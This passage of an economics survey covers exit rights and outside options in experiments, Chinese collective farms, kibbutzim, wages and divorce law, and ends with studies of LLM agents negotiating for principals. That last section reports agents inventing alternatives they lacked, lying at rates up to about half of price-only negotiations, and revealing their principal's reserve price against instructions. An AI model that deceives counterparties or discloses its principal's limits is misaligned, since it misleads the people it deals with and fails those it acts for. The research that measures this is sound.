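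When the leaver got slightly less than the other partner, people stayed in bad partnerships and shirked. After working hard and seeing the project fail, 9% left and 49% shirked. When both partners got the same payment of more than $1, 27% left and 25% shirked. An employee who wants severance pay has a similar reason to behave badly and wait for the employer to end the contract.

Of all the rules and payments Wilson and Wu tried, the rule that favoured the more cooperative partner produced the highest efficiency, 77%. The rule that favoured the leaver used the same two payments, so the difference in efficiency came from who received the smaller one. This supports the theoretical case for an exit cost that falls only on the shirker. In the experiment, though, a computer with a perfect record of both partners' choices decided who had cooperated more. A human judge would have less information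 and would sometimes penalise the wrong partner.

### Staying out and backing out

People can also protect themselves by refusing to join a project. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, compared this with the right to back out later. Each of two players had 20 tokens. A player earned 3 points for each token they kept, while each token they contributed earned both players 2 points. Both got 60 if neither contributed anything and 80 if both contributed everything. The pairs played only once, in one of three versions:

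- In the baseline version, both had to play.
- In the entry version, either could decline to play before anyone contributed, and both then got 61.
- In the exit version, either could cancel the game after seeing both contributions, and both then got 61.

People contributed 22% of their tokens in the baseline and entry versions, and 47% in the exit version. Self-interested players in the exit version should contribute at most two of their 20 tokens, because nobody would cancel a game that earned them more than the 61 points they get by cancelling. But many people cancelled such games. For example, if one player contributes 15 tokens and the other 10, they would earn 65 and 80 points. If the first player cancels, they lose 4 points and the other loses 19. Subjects who had contributed more than their partner cancelled 80% of the time.

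The threat of exit raised contributions, but actual exits offset almost all of the resulting gain in earnings. At least one player cancelled in 76% of pairs. The pairs that went ahead earned 76.4 points per person, but the average over all pairs was 64.6, compared with 64.5 in the baseline version.

People may have contributed more in the exit version partly because it was safer. They could always cancel, so nobody could end up with less than 61 by contributing. Nosenzo and Tufano think the threat to free-riders matters more, but their design does not separate the two effects. People might also cancel less often if they expected to meet again.

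The right to stay out could also have helped by sorting people. People who had cooperated in an earlier game expected 48% of the others to cooperate, compared with 31% among people who had not cooperated. If people had acted on these beliefs, cooperative people would have been more willing to join. But neither beliefs nor past cooperation significantly predicted who joined, while willingness to take risks did. Raising the payment for staying out from 61 to 70 led half of the subjects to stay out, but those who played still contributed only 22%.

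Other designs have sorted people more successfully. Nosenzo and Tufano cite an experiment by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which the option not to play a prisoner's dilemma increased cooperation. They also cite one by Jason Aimone and co-authors, in which subjects could give up some of their return from private investments to join a group. Cooperative people were more willing to make this sacrifice, and the groups they formed contributed more. Like a slow start in a new partnership, the sacrifice makes it less attractive to join just to exploit others.

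### Leaving for a new partner

In the experiments by Wilson and Wu and by Nosenzo and Tufano, people who left received a fixed payment, so a cheat could not move on to exploit a stranger. The experiments therefore did not test the situation in which, according to theory, a right to leave does the most harm.

In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, Kyle Hyndman and Dorothée Honhon had pairs of subjects play a version of the newsvendor game, in which people decide how much to stock before they know the demand. Subjects earned more on average when they had to stay with their partner than when they could leave and find a new one. Wilson and Wu, who describe the task as a coordination game, report that people ended partnerships too readily after short runs of bad results. The lower earnings seem to come from impatience with bad luck, so the experiment does not measure how many people would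 cheat one partner and then look for another.

Fear that a partner will leave can also break up a partnership. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul and colleagues had pairs contribute to a joint project with uncertain results, and varied how hard it was to leave. Higher barriers raised welfare because they kept pairs from separating when both would have gained by staying. When leaving was easy, people left too often, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave and did not want to be alone in the project.

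Changing partners has also helped cooperation. Wilson and Wu cite a network experiment by David Rand and co-authors in which people could drop some partners and take up others. Cooperation stayed much higher when they could do so often. Similarly, in the simulations by Graser and colleagues, cooperators left defectors and ended up with one another.

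## Evidence from collective farms, wages and divorce law

Governments sometimes change the terms of leaving a cooperative arrangement for a whole population. China's collective farms are the most disputed case. An, Li and Yang (2001) report in *China's Great Leap* that grain output fell from 200 million tons in 1958 to 143 million in 1960, and that demographers estimate 18 to 30 million premature deaths between 1959 and 1961. Economists disagree about whether the harvests failed partly because farmers had lost the right to withdraw from their collectives.

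### The right to withdraw from a Chinese collective

*Property Rights, Labor Mobility and Collectivization* (Sun, Lopez and Liu, 2016) distinguishes the stages of collective farming by what members owned and whether they could move. In the elementary cooperatives of 1954 and 1955, neighbours farmed together, but each household still owned its land, animals and tools. The advanced cooperatives of 1956 and 1957 took over this property. In 1958 the government merged the cooperatives into people's communes and stopped farmers from moving freely to the cities.

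Lin (1990), in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, argued that the main cause of the crisis was the loss of the right to withdraw from a collective, which he dates to the autumn of 1958. In his account, farm work is hard to supervise because a supervisor can't easily tell who has weeded carefully. Members also have little incentive to work harder. If forty households share a harvest equally, a household whose extra effort adds 40 kilos of grain gets only one of them. A collective therefore depends on a self-enforcing agreement, which members keep because they would lose by breaking it.

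As long as members could withdraw, hard workers would leave a collective in which others shirked. The collective would then break up, and the shirkers would lose whatever they had gained from farming together. Lin concluded that this threat kept people working, and that productivity collapsed once members could no longer leave.

Lin describes the change as one from a repeated game to a one-time game, in which self-interested players defect. Lin's point is that farmers in a commune could no longer respond to shirking by leaving, so each season gave them the incentives of a single round, even though they still farmed together year after year.

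### The 1993 symposium

Farmers who cannot leave a collective may still respond to shirking by shirking too. Xiao-yuan Dong and Gregory Dow made this objection in *Does Free Exit Reduce Shirking in Production Teams?*, one of several replies to Lin that the *Journal of Comparative Economics* published in 1993. In their model, a household that can farm profitably alone loses little if its collective breaks up, so it can shirk for a season and then leave. It loses more if it has to stay in a collective where everyone has stopped working.

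Dong and Dow found that restricting exit produces more effort in two situations. One is a team whose members value leisure about equally and gain only moderately from working on a larger scale. The other is a very large team whose members could make a living alone.

Lin answered that some households would rather shirk inside a collective permanently than work for themselves. Dong and Dow's argument fits households that could do well alone, and Lin's fits households that depended on the collective. Theory therefore cannot settle the matter without evidence about which kind of household was more tempted to shirk. Putterman and Skillman's model of exit costs allows for both.

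Retaliation would also be hard to carry out in a poor country, because villagers who are close to hunger would suffer terribly if everyone stopped working.

James Kung raised another, historical objection in *Transaction costs and peasants′ choice of institutions* (1993), where he asked whether the right to exit had solved free riding when Lin supposed it had. According to Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, Kung found little evidence that farmers had this right before 1958. If they didn't have it, its removal cannot explain what happened next.

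Lin's account has the advantage of explaining why productivity rose during the first years of collectivisation and fell afterwards. But Kung and Putterman (1997), in *China's collectivisation puzzle*, suggest instead that households may have gone on organising much of the farming themselves until 1958, whatever the official system. If so, the good years are not evidence that voluntary collectives worked well, because many of the collectives were collectives in name only.

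### What the harvest data can separate

Lin and Yang (1998), in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, defend Lin's hypothesis with data on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs used. Productivity dropped suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. Lin and Yang argue that such a long slump rules out several rival explanations. For example, communes were at first far too big to manage, but the authorities soon returned farming to small production teams. If size had been the problem, productivity should have recovered then.

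Bad weather does not explain the grain shortage of 1959 to 1961 well either. Natural disasters hit about 15% of the sown area in an average year of that period, twice the share in the three years before. But the figure was still 13% in 1962 and 1963, when the weather did little damage to grain supplies.

Lin and Yang also cite estimates that productivity rose by 20% or 32% when China returned to household farming after 1978. They treat this as indirect confirmation, but it is weak support for a theory about exit because the reform let each household keep what it grew beyond its obligations, which would have encouraged work even if the collectives had always been voluntary. Economists also disagree about how much the reform achieved. Sun and Chen report that Xu (2012) found no significant effect after correcting the timing in Lin's later study of the reform. Their own method gives a larger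 effect than the conventional estimates.

Even a complete explanation of the failed harvests would not fully explain the famine. Lin's 1990 article presents the loss of exit rights as the main cause of a catastrophe that killed 30 million people. Lin and Yang restrict the claim to farm output, and explain the deaths partly by a rationing system that guaranteed grain to city residents and left farmers with whatever remained after compulsory deliveries.

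An and colleagues tried to measure each cause of the fall in output. They combined provincial data for 1954 to 1977 with a 1999 survey, conducted in each province, on whether official rules had allowed farmers to withdraw in each year. They then estimated how grain output depended on land, labour, fertiliser, weather and other factors.

In the first estimate with an exit variable, removing the right to withdraw reduced grain output by 6.3%, a statistically significant effect. When the estimate also accounted for how much food farmers had and how much labour went into steel production, the loss fell to 2.7% and was no longer significant.

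On these figures, excessive procurement was the largest cause of the decline between 1957 and 1960, accounting for 51.7% of it. The state took so much grain that farmers were too malnourished to work properly. The diversion of land, labour and other resources accounts for 28.6%, communal dining halls and the radical policies associated with them for 17.5%, and bad weather for 16.2%. Greater use of fertiliser and irrigation offset part of the loss.

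In the published version, *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang (2005) attribute 61% of the decline to the two main policies together, diverting resources and excessive procurement, compared with more than 80% in the earlier paper. A change this large is a reason to treat any exact percentage with caution. Sun and colleagues note that Li and Yang still found no statistically significant effect of the right to withdraw.

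That null result is limited evidence against Lin because the 2.7% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 4%, which includes the original 6.3% loss. The estimate also uses data from 17 provinces instead of 23 and leaves out the earliest years.

A more basic problem is that, according to the survey answers, 15 of the 25 provinces (60%) had already removed exit rights by 1957, and the number rose only to 16 (64%) in 1959 and 1960. Even if losing the right cut a province's output by 6.3%, one more province losing it could explain almost none of a national collapse.

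Either the right had disappeared in most places before the crisis, which contradicts Lin's date, or the official rules do not reliably show what farmers could do. In the survey, more than a third of the provinces still allowed withdrawal in the middle of the Great Leap Forward, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

One of these causes may also have led to another. Sun and colleagues argue that the government could move so many workers out of farming because farmers had lost the freedom to leave and choose their own work. If so, a regression that includes both diverted labour and exit rights may attribute the effect of exit rights to diverted labour. The same could be true of procurement, since the government might have found it harder to take so much grain from farmers who could take their land back.

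On this account, losing the right to leave caused harm by exposing farmers to the state, whether or not they shirked more. Lin's theory, by contrast, concerns discipline among the members.

In their own estimates for 1950 to 1978, Sun and colleagues find that the same inputs would have produced about 26% more in elementary cooperatives than in communes, and about 19% more in advanced cooperatives. They conclude that restricting movement did up to five times as much harm as taking away private property. However, they identify each system only by its dates, so the communes' figure includes everything else that reduced output between 1958 and 1978. The elementary cooperatives' figure is based on only two years.

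Villagers' recollections suggest that the way teams paid their members also mattered. *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China* (Huaiyin Li, 2018) draws on interviews with 131 former members of production teams in 16 provinces. When teams paid by the day, members often described people idling until sunset or hoeing over the weeds without removing them. When teams paid by the amount of work done, people competed to do more. One villager estimated that four workers on piece rates could do the work of five on daily rates.

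Members could not freely leave under either form of pay, so a ban on exit did not make shirking inevitable. But piece rates encouraged careless work, and Lin's argument starts from the fact that many farm tasks are hard to measure. The interviews also took place about 35 years after collective farming ended, and the interviewers chose relatives, neighbours and acquaintances, so the recollections may not represent the whole country.

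In the Chinese case, both the right to leave and the value of leaving changed. A household that withdrew from an elementary cooperative still had its land and animals. After 1956, even if a household had been allowed to leave an advanced cooperative, it might have had little to farm with. The harvest data cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

### The kibbutz and forfeited property

Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared income equally, show more clearly what happens when people may leave but must give up shared property. Members could leave at any time, but they had no claim to a proportionate share of the houses, farms and factories, which belonged to the community, so members of a wealthy kibbutz gave up a lot by leaving.

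Equal sharing gives the most productive members the strongest reason to leave. Suppose a member gets 100 a year from the kibbutz in income and services, plus benefits worth 60 from its wealth, such as good housing. If she could earn 150 in a city, she stays. If the kibbutz loses half of that wealth, she would forfeit only 130 by leaving, so she does better to go, even though her earning power hasn't changed.

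In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), Ran Abramitzky studied how kibbutzim changed after a financial crisis in the 1980s. Many had borrowed heavily before the crisis, and it hit some much harder than others. He found that productive members were the most likely to leave, that greater wealth reduced departures, and that wealthier kibbutzim kept pay more equal. Stronger socialist ideology also helped to preserve equality. Many other kibbutzim began to base pay on a member's work.

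The right to leave stayed the same, so this evidence concerns the exit cost and therefore the net value of the fallback. It supports the idea that forfeiture can hold a sharing arrangement together. It is weaker evidence about effort, since a member who stays to keep a good house may still do little work. The comparison is also imperfect because debt may partly reflect bad management, which would give people another reason to leave.

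The kibbutz also had a safeguard that the Chinese commune lacked. People generally chose to join, and those who disliked the terms could leave, though they had to give something up. This loss affected who stayed, but it did not give the community unlimited power over its members.

### Unemployment benefits and wages

Employees in most countries are free to quit their jobs, so researchers can test whether a better fallback raises pay while the right to leave stays constant. In many economic models, the worker's fallback is unemployment, and the worker and employer split the gain from the job over that fallback. Higher unemployment benefits should therefore raise wages, even for people who never claim them.

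Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller tested this prediction with four Austrian reforms in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020). The reforms, between 1976 and 2001, changed benefits for workers in some earnings ranges but not in others, and the researchers compared how the two groups' wages changed. Austria suited the test because workers who quit could also claim benefits, after a four-week wait.

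To see what the usual model implies, let p be what the worker produces and f the worker's share of the gain from the job. If the job ended, the worker would spend a fraction u of the time unemployed on a benefit of b, and the rest in a new job at the same wage. The wage w is then

w = fp + (1 − f)[ub + (1 − u)w].

An extra euro of benefits raises the wage by

(1 − f)u / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − u)].

If u is one tenth and the two sides split the gain equally, the wage rises by 9 cents. If the worker gets only a tenth of the gain, it rises by 47 cents. A weak bargainer's pay responds more because it consists mostly of the fallback.

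Jäger and his co-authors calculated that, with realistic values, the Nash bargaining model predicts a wage rise of 24 to 48 cents for each extra euro of benefits. The measured rise was less than 1 cent, and they could reject anything above 3 cents. Wages hardly responded even among low-paid workers and those likely to be unemployed for a long time, for whom benefits should matter most.

The outside option principle predicts this result for an employee who would rather keep the job than live on benefits. The result also fits Hall and Milgrom's argument that neither side can credibly threaten to send a suitable worker back to unemployment. Split-the-difference fits it poorly if we use benefits as the disagreement payoff.

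But the result does not show that workers and employers bargain as the principle assumes, because pay that workers don't negotiate individually would not respond to their fallbacks either. Many employers announce a wage, and Austrian unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum pay for most industries.

The findings for people hired out of unemployment give some support to this simpler explanation. An unemployed applicant receives benefits while discussing pay with an employer, so the benefits are partly an inside option. Higher benefits should therefore raise wages in alternating-offer models too. Yet Jäger and his co-authors found no appreciable wage response among these hires. Perhaps the talks are too short for a few extra weeks of benefits to matter, or perhaps the two sides often don't bargain at all.

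### Job offers from other employers

A job offer is more likely than unemployment benefits to be a binding outside option, because accepting it can leave the worker better off. Both bargaining rules then predict a raise. *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (2019), by Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon, looks for this effect in Danish records. They reasoned that people often hear about vacancies from former colleagues, so a worker whose former colleagues are at expanding firms should hear of more opportunities than someone in a similar job with different contacts.

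Such expansions made workers more likely to change jobs and also raised pay. Job changes required a larger improvement in opportunities than raises did, as expected if employers raise pay to keep workers they might lose. The researchers inferred offers from hiring at the other firms rather than observing them, so they cannot show whether a particular raise matched or exceeded an offer.

The effect of outside options on wages seems to depend on the kind of worker. In *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* (2022), Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and colleagues studied people in Washington State who held two jobs. When the second job began to pay better, the first employer usually responded little, and workers became more likely to leave the first job. Clear raises went mainly to the best-paid quarter of workers. Others benefited from a better option mainly by taking it.

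These studies fit the Austrian result, since workers may leave for a better job but would rarely quit to live on benefits. However, the contrast is not a clean test of the outside option principle, because an employer may also infer from a job offer that the worker is more productive than it thought, and might give a raise for that reason alone.

Workers must also know what their options are. Jäger, Christopher Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, compared German workers' expectations with estimates of what they could earn elsewhere. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they switched firms expected a change of about 1%. Someone who earns €3,000 a month and could get €3,300 at another firm would expect about €3,030, and might not think a job search worthwhile.

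People in low-paying firms were especially likely to underestimate pay elsewhere. When the researchers told participants what similar workers earned, many revised their beliefs and their plans to search for another job or ask for a raise. A good outside option may therefore have no effect on pay because its holder doesn't know about it. The theory of empty threats would explain such a case wrongly, since the worker could gain by leaving and, if better informed, could credibly threaten to do so.

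Mistaken beliefs probably cannot explain the whole Austrian result, though, because the German study measured beliefs about other firms' wages, and changes in public benefits may be easier to learn about.

### Divorce without the other spouse's consent

Divorce reforms come closer than wage studies to testing the right to leave. Until the late 1960s, getting a divorce in the United States generally required the other spouse's cooperation or proof of a serious fault, such as cruelty or adultery. Many states then introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end the marriage alone.

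In theory, the right to divorce without a spouse's consent can help people who never divorce. Suppose a wife would gain 30 by leaving and her husband would lose 50. If he can block the divorce, he doesn't have to treat her any better. If she can leave without his consent, he has to make staying worth at least 30 more to her to keep her, and he has good reason to do so.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers examined the effects of divorce law reform in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006). States changed their laws at different times, so Stevenson and Wolfers could compare changes in reforming states with changes elsewhere over the same years. They used death records to count suicides, police reports to count murders, and two national surveys from 1976 and 1985 to measure violence between spouses.

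After the divorce law reforms, suicide among women fell by 8% to 16%, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10%. Domestic violence fell by roughly 30%, both by husbands against wives and by wives against husbands. No comparable fall was found in suicide among men.

The reform could have reduced violence by ending dangerous marriages or by improving those that continued. Divorce alone seems unlikely to explain such large effects. Wolfers found in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?* (2006) that divorces rose sharply after the reforms, but the rise disappeared within about a decade. But the effect on women's suicide grew over time, which fits a lasting change in how spouses treated each other.

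The evidence is stronger for suicide than for the other outcomes. Many states had changed their laws before the first violence survey in 1976, so the survey data for those states have no pre-reform baseline. The murder estimates are less precise and conflict with an earlier study, Thomas Dee's *Until Death Do You Part* (2003), which found no significant effect on the number of wives killed but an increase of about 21% in husbands killed by their wives.

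Andrew Goodman-Bacon's *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) used the suicide data to demonstrate a problem with a standard method of comparing states that reform at different times. The method may use states that have already reformed as a control group for those that reform later. If the benefit is still growing in the early states, reform looks less effective in the later states than it is. In this case the bias makes the fall in suicide seem too small, so it does not undermine the direction of the result. Stevenson and Wolfers had also reduced the problem by estimating the effect separately for each period after a reform.

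Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law*, Pablo Brassiolo (2016) found that after Spain made divorce easier in 2005, violence against married women fell by about 30% relative to violence against unmarried women living with a partner. In *Divorce Laws and Intimate Partner Violence*, Aixa García-Ramos (2021) found that violence increased after Mexican states introduced unilateral divorce. A husband who fears losing control may become more violent when his wife gains the right to leave, especially if she lacks the money to do so.

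The American divorce reforms mainly test the right to leave, but their effects also depend on the value of the fallback, including what a leaver keeps. Dee found that the increase in husbands killed was concentrated in states whose property laws favoured husbands, where a woman could end her marriage but might leave with very little. Some states also changed their rules on dividing property at around the same time as the reforms.

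Alessandra Voena studied this combination in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (2015). In states that required an equal division of property, unilateral divorce led couples to save more and wives to do less paid work. Voena uses a model to interpret this as a shift of resources towards wives who had previously received less than their husbands, since these wives could now leave without their husbands' consent and take half the property.

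Easier divorce also seems to have made couples more cautious about depending on each other. In *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital* (2007), Stevenson compared newly married couples across states. Where one spouse could divorce without the other's consent, couples were less likely to have children early, to support each other through education or to have one spouse do paid work while the other did housework. These effects held regardless of a state's property rules, but the effect on home buying depended on how the state would divide the home after a divorce.

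## Experiments with pairs of AI agents

People who bargain care about fairness, resent stingy offers and often misjudge what they could get elsewhere, so evidence about them may be a poor guide to how LLM agents will treat outside options. These agents are large language models that make offers and agreements for a principal. Researchers have begun to test them directly, mostly by having two of them bargain with each other.

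### A hold-up game between two models

Yao and colleagues ran Hoppe and Schmitz's hold-up game with two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, instead of people. They kept the original numbers but put them in thousands of dollars, so a seller could spend $8,000 to raise an item's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. They prompted each agent with the full rules and told it to maximise its principal's profit. Neither agent was shown the other's reasons or which model it was facing.

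The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios and played each under five contracts with three pairings of the models, for a total of 1,440 games. Four of the contracts came from the human experiment. The fifth mentioned 15 only as a commonly quoted, non-binding price. The researchers tripled all the amounts in half of the scenarios, but this table uses the original amounts.

| Contract | Sellers who invested | How the games ended | Joint gain |
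|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 288 | The buyer paid almost nothing for the unadapted item | 10 |
| Reference price of 15 | 0 of 288 | The buyer paid almost nothing for the unadapted item | 10 |
| Fixed price of 15 | 0 of 288 | The buyer refused to sign | 0 |
| Firm option at 15 | 288 of 288 | The buyer paid 15 for the adapted item | 14 |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 0 of 288 | The buyer let the option lapse and paid almost nothing | 10 |

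The agents differed most from people under the renegotiable option. It had raised investment among human pairs from 41.5% to 67.2%, but no agent invested under it. One Opus seller explained: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

The theory of hold-up predicts this result, because a seller that has already spent the 8 would lose more by refusing a low offer than by accepting it, so its threat to refuse is not credible.

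No seller invested without a firm option, so the games could not show how a buyer would treat a seller that did. Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents separately what they would do if the seller had already adapted the item. None exercised the renegotiable option, and none offered more than 1 for an item worth 22, or for one worth 66 in the tripled version. The sellers had judged their position correctly if they would have accepted such offers. The study doesn't test whether they would have, because no agent had to respond to a low offer after investing.

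### Whether the agents were following the payoffs

An agent told to maximise profit might just act out the textbook answer, so Yao and colleagues ran a further 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. Every seller still invested with a firm option, and none did with a renegotiable option or no contract. One of the two wordings of the rules still described the payoffs as profit, but the results were the same with the other wording.

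Hold-up is a standard topic in economics, so the models could also have been repeating a learned rule that firm options protect investment. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that investing under a firm option would be a mistake. In one game, the item was worth 14 to the buyer without the investment and 42 with it, and the option price was 10. The buyer would exercise the option either way, so investing would only cost the seller money. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind invested.

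In another kind of game, investing would secure the sale but at a loss, as when a seller has to spend 30 to sell at 21. Sol sellers refused to sign any such contract. Opus sellers reached the investment decision in nine games and declined to invest in all nine. So the evidence that the agents calculated is good for the first kind of mistake but limited for the second.

Yao and colleagues also reversed the bargaining power. A buyer agent chose how much to invest, and a simple program acted as the seller. When the program set the price, it left the agent almost nothing, so the agent's best choice was to invest nothing. When the agent set the price, the program accepted any offer of 0.5 or more, so the agent gained by investing. Opus and Sol made the best possible investment in all 768 decisions.

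Two smaller models did much worse when they had the power to set the price. The best attainable payoff averaged 137, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell short of it by an average of 89 and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 32. Most of Luna's shortfall came from offering the program far more than the minimum it would have accepted. Telling the models how the program would react cut the shortfall to 37 for Luna and 5 for Haiku. A weak agent may fail to use a strong position because it does not work out how little the other side would accept.

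The main results come from two models, and Opus never played against itself. The agents could not talk freely, make promises or meet again. Human pairs also played only once, so the lack of future dealings cannot by itself explain the difference between people and agents. Still, repeated dealings might make a renegotiable contract somewhat effective between agents too. The prompts stated every payoff, whereas a real supplier would have to guess what its work is worth to the customer.

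Yao and colleagues recommend that firms whose agents must invest first use an option that rules out renegotiation. Its price should be above both the seller's cost and the value of the unadapted item, but below the value of the adapted one. Renegotiation is hard to rule out, because if a buyer turned down the adapted item at 15, both sides would be better off trading it at 5 than not trading at all, and would want to drop the ban.

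### Refusing a deal worse than no deal

In the hold-up game, every agent's fallback was zero or a loss it had already incurred. Other studies test whether agents refuse a deal worth less to them than walking away, as both theories of bargaining assume they will.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. In one version, the responder was guaranteed 40 points for refusing and received a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. A responder maximizing its points should refuse every offer below 40.

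Only one of the twelve models in the study began accepting offers at the right level, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Two others raised their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold at all. The models have openly available weights and can run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional deliberation mode that some of them have. The results are weak evidence about leading models, but a firm might well choose a small, cheap model to handle thousands of minor purchases.

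Larger models rarely accept a deal that is worse than quitting when the comparison is simple. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, haggle over products in 15,000 negotiations. Each agent had a private price limit and could quit at any time for a payoff of zero. In a third of the cases, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would mean a loss for at least one side. Depending on the model, buyers accepted a losing price in at most 0.4% of these cases and sellers in 0% to 2.3%. The prompts helped by requiring agents to calculate their payoff before every decision and forbidding losses.

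More recent models did better still on TERMS-Bench, a test that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The simulated opponent sets its prices by fixed rules and uses a language model only to word its messages. Each of 13 models faced 600 cases in which no deal could benefit both sides. Twelve models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so only once.

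However, counting bad deals can make agents look more disciplined than they are. The simulated opponent never accepts a loss, so an agent may offer a price beyond its own limit and avoid a bad deal only because the opponent refuses. GLM-5.1, one of the best bargainers when a deal was possible, sometimes made such offers when no deal was possible.

Refusing bad deals is harder when an agent has to work out whether a deal is bad. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller settled both a quantity and a total payment. The seller's cost was 30 per unit, so it would lose 100 by selling 80 units for 2,300. The buyer had to estimate how many units it could resell. Although the prompts told both sides to reject losses, the weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with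 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu conclude that firms using weaker models need an automatic profit check before any contract takes effect.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives each side its own BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. It defines an acceptable deal as one worth more to both parties than their BATNAs, and measures an agent's success by its share of the surplus above the two BATNAs. Most of the 13 models never accepted less than their BATNA. The worst, ERNIE-4.5, did so 5% of the time.

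Those figures overstate how well language models in general perform, because Zhu and colleagues tested only models that had passed a screening. They began with 326 models and screened them partly by whether they walked away from a negotiation in which no deal was possible.

Training can also weaken an agent's readiness to leave. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models on examples of skilled bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. In further training, they rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1. The models then closed more deals but lost some of the increase in their share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

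The technical standards that let agents contact each other do not prevent losing deals. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that the Agent2Agent protocol, which many companies have adopted, specifies how agents exchange messages but does not require that a deal leave each side at least as well off as no deal. The paper proposes software that checks every message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. In small trials with two models, this software made the outcomes less variable. But it could stop a losing deal only if it knew the principal's fallback, so a principal would have good reason to run the check itself rather than leave it to a shared platform.

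### Disclosing a fallback and inventing one

An agent can respect its limit and still bargain badly by revealing that limit to the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each bargain over a house with a copy of itself. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. When the agents could chat, sellers from three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, contrary to their instructions.

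The typical price among people was $230,000, halfway between the limits. With two of the models, it was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Disclosure may not fully explain this, because the prompts in at least the later versions of the game gave buyers a target price of $225,000. A buyer that opened at that price and held firm was following its instructions.

Some agents also claimed alternatives they did not have. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented a BATNA 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano did so 5% of the time, compared with 3% for people. The models did this more often when the prompt left out details of the house and recent sales nearby, perhaps because they had fewer facts to cite.

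Zhu and colleagues measured lying of all kinds, using other language models as judges. The rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. For several models it rose sharply when price was the only issue, from 23% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6% to 47% for o4-mini. The researchers suggest that when only price is in dispute, most arguments rest on claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote.

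Agents that lied more than their opponents won a larger share of the surplus, but even the difference between always lying and never lying was associated with a gain of only about 3 percentage points. This is a correlation across negotiations, so it does not show that lying caused the gain.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether a stronger alternative gets an agent a better price. For instance, they told a strong seller that demand was high and that another serious buyer had visited, and they told a weak seller that there was a recession and it had to sell. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the prompts included details of the house.

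| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

If alternatives mattered, prices should be higher with a stronger seller and lower with a stronger buyer. Two models always settled at the same end of the range. o4-mini did far worse as a strong seller than as a weak one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved at all in the expected direction, and only between strong and weak buyers. These models are now old and small, so the table is better evidence that an agent can ignore its alternatives than that current agents do.

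### Exploiting the other side's limit

Whether disclosure hurts an agent depends on how the other agent uses the information. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling some agents the simulated opponent's price limit, how urgently it wanted a deal, and how tough it was. They compared each agent's earnings with those of a near-ideal strategy computed for the simulation. The information closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, but only about 2% of it for GPT-4o-mini. A weak agent may therefore be unable to use disclosures that a capable one can fully exploit.

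The stronger agents were much worse at finding a limit themselves. When the researchers supplied only the correct odds that the opponent was of each kind, given its offers so far, Opus 4.7 closed just 1% of the gap. All 13 models also earned less when the opponent's messages reflected its true attitude than when the messages were uninformative. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much, although they could have expected more from a friendly opponent.

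In the study by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 found out what others would accept by making a series of offers. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, came down quickly, and took 77% of the surplus on average. Buyers that conceded early did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, got 24% of the surplus on average and only about 12% against o3. An agent can evidently reveal its limit through its concessions without stating it.

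Accommodating buyers did not close more deals. As a buyer, Flash reached agreement in 86% of the cases where both sides could gain, the lowest rate of the five models, while o3 did so in 98%.

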